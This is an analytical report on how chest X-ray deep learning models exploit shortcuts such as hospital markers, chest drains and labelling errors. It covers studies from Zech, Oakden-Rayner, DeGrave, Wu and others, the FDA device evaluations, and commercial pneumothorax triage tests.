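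The calculation also changes how to interpret the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. All the Indiana films came from one hospital system, so the network could not improve its score there by telling Mount Sinai films from NIH films. Its Indiana score should instead be compared with its scores within each training hospital, 0.805 and 0.733, and it was no lower than either. The network also did better in Indiana than those trained at a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756), though later studies give a better test of whether pooling data helps. The 0.931 should not be read as the accuracy that any one hospital could expect.

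### Moving the cases from one hospital to the other

Zech and colleagues also tested the explanation by experiment. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. They then trained a new network on each group.

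*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, gives the results for all five groups. The third column of the table was added for this report and repeats the calculation above to show what a program would score by sorting the films by hospital alone.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
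|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had the same prevalence, the network did about equally well on the internal and Indiana tests. As the prevalences moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. A developer choosing among the five networks by internal results would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

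The internal rise is well established, because the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced group (0.707 to 0.772) and the group with the highest internal result (0.885 to 0.914) do not overlap. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the corresponding intervals (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) do overlap. All four unbalanced groups did worse there than the balanced one, and in each direction of imbalance, the more unbalanced group did worse. But the researchers tested every network on the same 39 films with pneumonia, so these results are not independent of one another.

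Changing the prevalence also changed where the pneumonia cases came from. With a prevalence of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai. The network was therefore trained on hardly any examples of pneumonia from the NIH, and this lack of variety could account for part of the fall in performance in Indiana. It is a less likely explanation for the rise in internal performance, because that rise also occurred when nearly all the cases came from the NIH, where the jointly trained network had ranked films less accurately than at Mount Sinai.

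### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

The experiment supports the idea that a network can use the hospital as a clue, but it does not establish that this caused every drop in performance in the main comparisons. A network trained only on NIH X-rays, for example, had no second hospital in its training data to distinguish from the NIH.

Differences in labelling could explain some of the losses. In Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports. At the NIH, software assigned them using handwritten rules. At Mount Sinai, the researchers trained their own software on reports they had labelled by hand. In a test on 122 reports, this software found 34 of the 41 that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly marked 7 others as positive, so about one in six of its positive labels was wrong. It also counted possible pneumonia as positive, which helped raise the prevalence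 at Mount Sinai. A network can exploit a difference in prevalence whether the difference comes from sicker patients or looser labels.

Tests by Cohen and colleagues give further reason to suspect the NIH labels. The NIH-trained network did poorly on pneumonia, and networks from other hospitals did poorly on NIH films but well on other collections. When Cohen and colleagues compared the original NIH labels with later ones for the same films, the F1 score for pneumonia was as low as 10%. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because one of the later sets of labels counted any cloudy area in the lung as pneumonia. Still, two of the three significant falls in Zech and colleagues' study were between the NIH and Mount Sinai, whose labelling rules clearly differed.

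Labelling rules can't explain every loss between hospitals. The same software labelled the Boston and Stanford collections, although radiologists at the two hospitals may word their reports differently. Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard image network to recognise six labels on the Boston films. Its average AUC was 0.873 in Boston and 0.516 at Stanford, barely better than guessing. When they trained on the Stanford films instead, the average AUC was 0.828 at Stanford and 0.563 in Boston.

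Such a complete failure is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' finding that networks recognised enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs fairly well across hospitals. It might be due to a difference in how the two collections' image files were processed. The result is evidence that accuracy can fall even when the labelling software stays the same, but it is a poor guide to how far accuracy usually falls.

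Indiana had only 39 cases, so the results there were imprecise. The Mount Sinai-trained network had an AUC of 0.756, with an interval from 0.674 to 0.838. Its internal AUC was 0.802, so its true AUC at Indiana could have been much lower or slightly higher than that.

A network can also score higher at another hospital than at the one where it was trained. Ridley's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes a 2019 study of networks that separated normal from abnormal chest films. A network trained on NIH films had an AUC of 0.900 at the NIH and 0.924 at Rhode Island Hospital, because the films there were easier to classify. It was still less accurate on those films than a network of the same design trained at Rhode Island, which had an AUC of 0.960.

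Zech and colleagues describe how a network might do better in another hospital's test even if its ability has not improved. Its developers may have trained and tested it on every available film, including unclear ones with unreliable labels, while the other hospital tests it on clear examples that a doctor has chosen.

Later evidence suggests that moderate losses are typical. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a fall of 10% or less. The three significant falls in Zech and colleagues' study were somewhat larger than average, at 7%, 11% and 12% of the internal AUC, and the pooled test had inflated the largest.

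### Two departments of one hospital

Zech and colleagues found that the clue remains even when a hospital trains a network on its own patients and uses it nowhere else. They trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It was right for all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films in the test.

The wards used Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and these images also carried distinctive text. The researchers discovered this only later, when they looked through the images by hand.

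Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%), so a network could use the department to predict it. But sorting by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than chance, because the prevalences were fairly close and only 7% of these films came from the emergency department.

The difference between portable and other films may have mattered more. If the two percentages apply to films as well as patients, the paper's totals imply that about 17% of the remaining Mount Sinai films, most of which came from fixed machines, were positive. A model that simply ranked the ward and emergency portables above all other films would then have an AUC of about 0.60 without using the lungs. Part of the Mount Sinai-trained network's internal AUC of 0.802 could have come from this difference, but the researchers did not test this.

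The clue could be stronger at a hospital that combines films from intensive care and an outpatient clinic. It would also be reliable only while each department kept its machines. If the emergency department bought the same model as the wards, its patients' scores could rise even though their lungs were no different. An internal test on films from before the purchase would not detect this. Measuring the AUC separately for each department and type of machine would at least show how well the network ranks patients without that clue.

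## Chest drains and other shortcuts, from 2019

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found that a network trained on the NIH films often missed a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert between the ribs to let out air trapped around the lung. Doctors have usually already found the collapsed lung in patients with a drain, so the patients who need an alert are mostly those without one. Unlike the markers on films, which differ between hospitals, drains look much the same everywhere.

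### How a treatment can predict the disease

A patient with a pneumothorax may have several X-rays. The first shows the air but no drain. After inserting a drain, doctors order more X-rays to check its position and see whether the lung has re-expanded. If some air remains, these later X-rays also show a pneumothorax, so a hospital's collection can contain many more pneumothorax X-rays with a drain than without one.

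In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) counted the tubes in 4,758 chest X-rays from SIIM-ACR, a public pneumothorax collection. They had chosen equal numbers with and without pneumothorax.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,753 | 626 |
| No pneumothorax | 266 | 2,113 |

Based on these counts, a program that recognised only tubes would have a sensitivity of 0.74, a specificity of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.81. It would miss all 626 untreated cases.

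A network that also examines the lungs can still go wrong. In these films the odds of a pneumothorax are 6.6 to 1 with a chest drain and 1 to 3.4 without one. If the lungs alone suggested a 50% risk, a network that treated the drain as separate evidence would raise the risk to 87% for a patient with a drain and lower it to 23% for a patient without one. With an alert threshold of 50%, it would not flag the untreated patient.

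### The network's results with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a network that Zech had already published, a copy of CheXNet trained on the NIH films. Those films have labels for 14 conditions but none for drains.

A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the test films for drains so the team could compare the network's performance with and without them. Drains appeared in 80% of the test films with a pneumothorax.

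| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for this kind of network, so the usual test showed no sign of a problem.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. If the researchers had compared both groups of cases with the same healthy films, the overall AUC would be the average of the two results weighted by the number of cases, or about 0.91. The reported 0.87 is lower, which suggests that they compared the groups with different healthy films or that the 80% does not apply to exactly the same cases.

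The gap also does not prove that the drain caused the better result. The researchers expected the network to do better on cases with drains partly because those films were more common in training and had more accurate labels. Larger pneumothoraces might also be easier to see and more likely to need a drain, but Li and colleagues' counts give that explanation little support. In their collection, 77% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces had a drain, compared with 71% of the largest quarter.

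A cleaner test uses equal numbers of films with both disease and a drain, disease only, a drain only, and neither. A program that recognised only drains would then do no better than guessing. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses such test sets for networks deliberately trained on films in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subgroups in which a model may perform badly. A good overall score can hide poor performance in a small subgroup because larger subgroups dominate the score. For example, if 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have drains, a model might find 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the 20 without drains. Its sensitivity would be 0.86, even though it missed half of the untreated patients.

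The researchers say such failures are more likely when a subgroup is rare, has subtle signs, is poorly labelled or lacks a spurious feature that the model relies on. They tested for these conditions in the NIH chest films, in hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and in MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal".

| Condition | Subgroup | Measure | Overall | Subgroup |
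|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, 13% of hip fractures | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.911 |
| Subtle signs | Hip fractures that are hard to see | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Poor labels | Joints damaged by wear | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Spurious feature | Pneumothorax without a drain | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 |

These conditions overlap. Worn joints have subtle signs, and the original labels also marked only 60% of them as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Rarity does not always lead to poor performance. Only 11% of the abnormal limb films showed metal implants, yet the network's AUC for them was 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see.

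The harm also depends on the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the missed joint damage matters much to patients, since it is rarely urgent or unexpected. They consider the pneumothorax result far more worrying because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

All of these gaps appeared on films from the collections that had supplied the training data. An internal test can therefore reveal hidden stratification, provided that somebody labels the right subgroups. Labelling them in advance works only for subgroups that a doctor has thought of, whereas reviewing errors depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern and can miss rare cases. (Algorithms can also search for failing subgroups, as the researchers showed with the drains.)

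### Later tests of the drain shortcut

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites two teams that repeated the comparison. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in the NIH films and in CheXpert, Stanford's collection. Sourget and colleagues found that six newer models, trained to match X-rays with text, also did better on films with drains.

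Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They took MedCLIP, a model trained on other chest X-ray collections, left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its output to detect pneumothorax in NIH films. The AUC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without.

Faulty drain labels may have affected this result. Non-experts had labelled drains by hand in the films with a pneumothorax, but the team used software to label those without. The team inspected five images and found that the labels had missed a drain in three. Also, 46% of the test films without a pneumothorax were labelled as having a drain, compared with 11% in Li and colleagues' collection. If the labels were wrong that often, the groups with and without drains were too mixed to compare reliably.

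Other researchers have had to train software to find drains. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test films and classified 97.1% of the films correctly. The detector used for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 films, so the researchers discarded the films with the least certain predictions.

Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models, large networks that are trained on broad collections of images and can be adapted to particular tasks. With only a simple classifier added, the models detected pneumothorax in the SIIM-ACR films with AUCs from 0.870 to 0.964. The researchers then compared small pneumothoraces with and without a tube and concluded that the models were using tubes as a shortcut. Training on more varied images had not removed the problem.

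### COVID-19 detectors trained on mismatched collections

In 2020 several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all those of uninfected patients from another. A network could then infer the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images.

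DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach to see what such networks learn. They assembled a second dataset that seemed safer because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and used the other as the external test. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, according to their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

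| Training films with COVID-19 | Training films without | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408, from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from the NIH | Above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in the region | Above 0.99 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Taking the infected and uninfected patients from one region had not helped. The films still came from different hospitals and periods, and the two groups from separate collections.

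The researchers checked two other explanations for the fall. The networks' complexity might have made them rely more on irrelevant details, but simpler networks also lost accuracy. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

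They then traced which parts of the films the networks used, first by mapping the areas that most influenced each score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

Such maps show which parts of a film a network responds to, but not which features in those parts matter. The researchers therefore trained another pair of networks to alter films of uninfected patients until they resembled films of infected ones, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually gave the altered films the opposite diagnosis, so they must have relied largely on features that had changed.

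Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, leaving the lungs untouched. The estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These results come from individual X-rays, so they show that a marker or a patient's position can change the output greatly, but not how often this decides a diagnosis.

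Later work suggests that the way researchers assemble a collection strongly affects whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for differences in sharpness and contrast that predicted COVID-19. The researchers found both in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in any of three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason why few COVID-19 imaging models were clinically usable a year into the pandemic.

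The same mistake still occurs. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a 2026 study of eye photographs, combined images of seven categories from several sources. The researchers then found that the images of diabetic eye disease were 1,024 pixels wide, while the others were 512. Width alone could show whether an image belonged to the diabetic group in 11,221 of 11,223 cases. The researchers rebuilt the collection and reported both sets of results.

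### Which shortcuts an external test exposes

A local shortcut is a feature that predicts the disease at one hospital but not at others, such as the text label that one hospital's portable X-ray machine leaves on its films. A model that relies on the shortcut is less accurate at other hospitals, so testing it there reveals the problem.

A universal shortcut predicts the disease at most hospitals. Doctors everywhere put drains in patients with a pneumothorax, so a network that relies on drains may do equally well elsewhere. If drains were as common at a second hospital as in the SIIM-ACR films, both in patients with a pneumothorax and in those without, the program that recognised only drains would have an AUC of 0.81 there too. A developer could present this as a successful external test, even though the program would miss every pneumothorax patient without a drain at both hospitals.

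DeGrave and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their COVID-19 networks. A network can easily recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, even in images from other hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the external test data, the network can use it to score well on the external test. Infected and uninfected patients were also positioned differently, in similar ways in both datasets.

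The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. That may be right, but they measured only the half of it that was lost at other hospitals. They did not measure how much of the rest came from sex, position or other features that worked in both datasets.

How widely a shortcut works depends on the patients. Suppose an emergency department tests the tube-only program on patients' first X-rays, when 10% of patients with a pneumothorax and 1% of those without one already have a tube. The program's AUC would fall to about 0.55. An external test can therefore expose reliance on drains if most of its patients are untreated, but probably won't if its patients and treatment practices are similar to those at the training hospital.

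Measuring accuracy separately in untreated patients avoids this dependence on the mix, and a developer can do it at the training hospital. But that test would not show whether a network relies on local markers, because the same markers would appear on the untreated patients' films. A network can have both problems, and they need different tests.

### A commercial model that did well without drains

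Models need not rely on drains. In 2018, Taylor and colleagues tried to discourage this by including some films with drains among their negative examples. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect up to 124 findings, including drains. Its training therefore rewarded the network for recognising a drain as a separate finding.

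The test covered 2,557 chest examinations, about 43% from the public Boston collection and the rest from a private radiology provider in Australia. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each examination and had access to the patient's earlier and later images and CT reports where available. They distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which the trapped air is under pressure.

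| Patients | AUC, simple pneumothorax | AUC, tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Without a drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Without fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Without air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

The researchers had decided in advance that only a fall of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. That is generous for a model this accurate, since a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of wrongly ranked pairs. But the result for simple pneumothorax without a drain was much better than required, with a confidence interval for the difference that ran from a loss of 0.002 to a gain of 0.011.

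This is strong evidence that the model could recognise a collapsed lung without relying on a drain, because the tube-only program would have an AUC of 0.5 in patients without drains. But the group included only 65 cases of simple pneumothorax and 39 of tension pneumothorax, and the researchers had selected the examinations to cover a wide range of disease. A hospital could see a different mix, including more cases that are hard to detect.

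Annalise.ai, the product's developer, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the other two was Oakden-Rayner, who had led the 2019 study and declared no competing interests. His involvement gives some reassurance about how the researchers defined the subgroups, but it does not make the study independent.

The test patients were not in the training data, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that they were drawn from the same population as the training patients. The study was therefore close to an internal test, despite covering two countries, and it can't show whether the model relied on features specific to those sites.

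It also can't show why the model did well. The researchers credit the 124 labels, and point out that the patient's position, the only tested characteristic without a label in training, gave the lowest AUC. But a pneumothorax is harder to see when a patient lies flat, whatever labels the network learned from. To test their explanation, they would have needed to compare the model with the same network trained on the same films without the extra labels.

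Seah and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for patients with and without drains, so it doesn't show whether one threshold would work for both groups. Suppose a model gives patients without drains a score of 0.4 if they have a pneumothorax and 0.1 if they don't, and gives patients with drains 0.9 and 0.6. The AUC is a perfect 1.0 in both groups, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every patient with a drain and miss every pneumothorax in patients without one. To rule this out for Annalise CXR, a hospital would need to know the model's sensitivity in patients without drains at the threshold the hospital intends to use.

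## The pneumothorax triage study of 2021 and later tests of similar systems

In April 2021 Eric Wu, James Zou and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published *How medical AI devices are evaluated* in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers examined how companies had tested the AI devices the FDA had authorised. At the time, the FDA had cleared four devices that triage chest X-rays for pneumothorax, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*. The researchers also trained their own pneumothorax models to see what a test at a single hospital could miss.

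### What companies disclosed about their tests

The FDA publishes a summary for each device, which may give the number of patients and hospitals in the test. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the summaries of 130 AI devices that the agency authorised from January 2015 to December 2020. Companies had tested 126 of the devices only retrospectively, on data collected before the device was in use. The other four had a prospective study, which collects and analyses data while the device is running. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study.

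A retrospective test can measure how well software reads stored films, but not what doctors do with the result. For example, a doctor might wrongly assume a film is normal because there was no alert.

In the brief, 93 devices had no public information on a multi-site assessment, and 41 had a reported number of test sites. These counts add up to 134, but four devices are in both groups because their summaries reported only one test site. Counting those four once makes the totals consistent with the brief's other figures.

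| Test sites given in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| No number given | 89 |
| One | 4 |
| Two | 8 |
| Three or more | 29 |
| **Total** | **130** |

These figures cover only the testing that companies disclosed, and they may have done more. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021), the university's own account of the study, states that many devices were tested at only one or two sites, but the summaries show this for just 12 of the 130. The true number could be much higher, because the summaries for 89 devices don't give the number of sites, though some of those devices may have been tested at many hospitals.

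The number of sites also doesn't reveal how many of the 37 multi-site tests were external.

Many of the tests were also small. The summaries of 59 devices gave no sample size, and the median among the others was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had a disease and a device found 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. Splitting those patients between hospitals would leave too few to compare one hospital with another. Only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned results for demographic groups such as men and women.

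### Three models tested at three hospitals

For the case study, Wu and colleagues trained a leading network design for chest X-rays three times, once each on data from patients at the NIH, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They then tested each of the three models on new patients from its own hospital and on patients from the other two.

The NIH-trained model did well at the NIH and much worse at Stanford and Beth Israel. The brief reports that performance fell substantially for models from all three hospitals, but it gives no AUCs. Stanford HAI describes the Stanford-trained model as almost 10% less accurate at the other two sites. If that refers to the AUC, a model with an AUC of 0.90 at Stanford would have about 0.80 elsewhere if the drop is in percentage points, or about 0.81 if it is relative. Either would be a larger loss than the 6% average in the 2022 review of radiology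 models.

These were research models, not the four cleared devices. A company may train its product on far more films, from more hospitals and with better labels. The case study shows that a pneumothorax model can do well in a test at the hospital where it was trained and poorly at another, and the audit shows that the public often can't tell whether a company checked for this. Neither part of the study measured how well a cleared device works.

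### The gap between white and Black patients

At Beth Israel, the researchers also compared the models' AUC in white and Black patients. Accuracy was higher for white patients, according to Stanford HAI's brief. A footnote gives the size of the gap for each model but does not name the two outside models.

| Model, tested on Beth Israel patients | AUC gap | Ratio to the local model's gap |
|---|---|---|
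| Trained at Beth Israel | 0.024 | 1 |
| One outside model | 0.043 | 1.8 |
| The other outside model | 0.109 | 4.5 |

The figures 1.8 and 4.5 are ratios between gaps, but the main text of the brief wrongly presents them as factors by which accuracy fell. A 4.5-fold fall would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to 0.20, far worse than guessing.

The local model put about 2 fewer pairs in every 100 in the right order among Black patients than among white patients. The worse of the outside models put about 11 fewer in the right order. A hospital that bought that model after seeing only its overall result would not know about this difference.

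The ratios depend heavily on the smallest gap, which chance could easily have changed. The brief gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of Black patients with a pneumothorax. If the test included 100 such patients and a model had an AUC of 0.85 among them, the 95% confidence interval for that AUC would extend about 0.05 in each direction, twice the local gap. Since all three models read the same films, comparisons between them are more precise than this interval suggests, but the factor of 4.5 is still much less certain than the existence of a wide gap.

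Using the same films also helps narrow down the cause of the wider gaps. If films of Black patients at Beth Israel were simply harder to read, the local model should have done worse on them too, so the outside models' wider gaps must come from their training or from chance. A difference in training need not involve race. For example, if Black patients at Beth Israel more often had their X-rays taken in bed, a model trained mostly on standing patients would do worse on them whatever the race of the patients it was trained on.

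### Whether demographics explain the lost accuracy

Wu and colleagues attribute the variation between hospitals to differences in patient demographics. They also list equipment, technicians' standards, image-storage formats and disease prevalence among the things that vary between sites. Prevalence would not change the AUC, but the others could, and the experiment did not separate their effects from those of demographics.

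A rough calculation suggests that race alone can't account for a loss of almost 10%. The widest gap between the two groups' AUCs in any model was 0.109. A model's overall AUC is approximately an average of the two groups' AUCs, so if the share of Black patients were 20 percentage points higher at the second hospital than at the first, that model's overall AUC would fall by 0.20 × 0.109, or about 0.02.

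Age might matter more. Rafferty and Rajan measured how well a standard network performed in three age groups at the hospital where it was trained, averaging the results over six labels, including pneumothorax.

| Age group | AUC, trained and tested at the NIH | AUC, trained and tested at Stanford | Share of NIH patients | Share of Stanford patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.851 | 0.597 | 31.8% | 19.1% |
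| 40 to 64 | 0.938 | 0.883 | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| 65 and over | 0.612 | 0.746 | 11.9% | 32.3% |

These figures allow an estimate of the effect of patients' ages alone. Weighting the NIH-trained network's three results by Stanford's age mix instead of the NIH's lowers their average by about 0.06. Weighting the Stanford-trained network's results by the NIH's age mix instead of Stanford's lowers their average by only about 0.01. Age could therefore explain a good part of a moderate loss when a network moves from the NIH to Stanford, but almost none of a loss in the other direction. In Rafferty and Rajan's own cross-hospital test, the NIH-trained network's AUC was 0.405 lower at Stanford, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

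The three collections also differ in which patients they include and how ill those patients were. According to Rafferty and Rajan, critically ill patients are overrepresented in the Boston films, while the Stanford films include both inpatients and outpatients. Patients in intensive care often lie flat, and many have tubes and other devices visible on the film. Researchers could test the demographic explanation by selecting patients from two hospitals with the same mix of age, sex and race. If a model still lost accuracy, demographics could not be the whole cause.

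### Errors in the public labels

The films from all three hospitals belong to public collections whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 20 films labelled as showing a pneumothorax from each of the Boston and Stanford collections.

| | Boston films | Stanford films |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist agreed with the label | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
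| Second radiologist agreed | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Each group had only 20 films, so the true rates of agreement could be anywhere from about 8% to 61%. Some of the disagreement also arises because the films are hard to read. Across all six labels, the two radiologists disagreed with each other about roughly a fifth of the films, mostly because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing wrong or could not make out the disease.

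The original reports suggest that when a radiologist and the software disagreed, the software was usually wrong. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the 120 Stanford films in the audit, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. Pneumothorax was a partial exception in the Boston films. In most cases where the report supported the software, a radiologist had changed a label of pneumothorax or pneumonia to fluid around the lung.

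*Towards Automatic Detection of Pneumothorax in Emergency Care with Deep Learning* (Ibañez Caturla, Berná Mestre and Martinez Mozos, 2025) cites a much larger check, in which expert radiologists reviewed every film in the NIH collection for pneumothorax. Of the 5,302 films labeled positive, 2,231 showed no pneumothorax. Of the 106,818 films without the label, 2,067 showed one.

The two kinds of error almost cancel out, so the total falls only from 5,302 to 5,138. A researcher who checked the collection's prevalence would find it nearly right, at 4.7% instead of 4.6%. Yet only 58% of the positive labels were correct, and they included only 60% of the real cases.

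Such errors lower the AUC that a good model can achieve. Let *p*₁ be the share of positively labelled films that really show the disease and *p*₀ the share of negatively labelled films that do. If the errors have nothing to do with how the films look, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (true AUC − 0.5)

For the NIH labels, *p*₁ is 0.579 and *p*₀ is 0.019, so the labels preserve only 56% of a model's advantage over guessing.

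| True AUC | AUC measured against the NIH labels |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 |

A flawless detector from another hospital could therefore seem mediocre when tested at the NIH, and the fall to 0.75 that Taylor and colleagues measured there in 2018 may overstate the drop in their models' performance.

But the NIH-trained network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied had an AUC of 0.87 on NIH films, higher than the 0.78 that the formula gives for a flawless detector. The label errors are therefore probably not random, and a network can learn to predict some of them. Ibañez Caturla and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Some films labelled as pneumothorax show a chest tube but no visible air, because treatment has already worked. A network that learns to call these films positive scores better against the faulty labels than one that reads them correctly.

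This gives a locally trained model an advantage unrelated to disease, because it has learned its own hospital's labelling patterns. It loses that advantage at a hospital that labels differently. This may explain part of the NIH-trained model's drop in performance in the 2021 study. It is a weaker explanation for the Stanford-trained model's drop at Beth Israel, since the same software labelled both collections.

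### Later tests with better results

Three later tests of pneumothorax detectors produced better results than the 2021 case study. The first, *Deep Learning Systems for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, appeared three months after the case study, in July 2021. It describes a model trained on the NIH and Stanford collections together. The model's AUC was 0.93 in an internal test and between 0.91 and 0.98 on six external datasets.

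One of the six was the Beth Israel collection, on which the model had an AUC of 0.92. Wu and colleagues had tested an NIH-trained and a Stanford-trained model on films from the same hospital and found substantial losses. Training on both collections may have raised the model's score, but the choice of test films and labels may have raised it too. The external tests used a case-control design, in which researchers select patients with and without the disease separately, which can leave out many of the ambiguous films that radiologists see in a hospital. Two radiologists agreed on the label for each film, which removed most of the labelling errors.

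More accurate labels in the external tests than in the internal one can also hide a loss of accuracy at other hospitals. The confidence interval for the internal AUC was only about 0.01 wide, which implies well over 1,000 films with a pneumothorax. Two radiologists are unlikely to have reviewed that many, so the internal test may have used the collections' original labels. If so, errors in those labels would have lowered the internal AUC but not the external ones, and the model could have been less accurate at other hospitals without its AUC falling.

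The model did worse on small pneumothoraces (0.88) than on large ones (0.96), and about equally well whether or not the patient had a chest drain. A hospital that sees mostly small pneumothoraces should therefore expect a result closer to 0.88, even if its films are otherwise no different.

In 2022, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in the Boston area, tested a commercial triage version of the Annalise software that Seah and colleagues had studied. At four hospitals it had an AUC of 0.979, a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. Innolitics gives the same AUC, for 949 films, in its summary of the product's FDA filing.

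For every film with a pneumothorax, the Boston researchers also selected the next film without one from the same X-ray machine, so the software could not identify a pneumothorax by recognising the machine. Up to three chest radiologists then read each film without seeing the original report.

However, the test included an unusual number of severe cases because the researchers had searched specifically for tension pneumothorax, which made up 128 of the 435 positive films. The software flagged all 128. Its overall sensitivity implies that it found about 282 of the other 307, or 92%. That is still high, and a better guide to what a hospital with few tension cases could expect.

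The product also had an advantage in its training data, which Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* describes as more than 750,000 films, each labelled by three radiologists. The article also reports that the vendor funded the study and helped design it and prepare the manuscript. A hospital would have more reason to trust the result if an unconnected team had repeated the test, although the vendor's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, and the vendor did not choose the correct answers for the films.

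### A two-country test at the vendor's threshold

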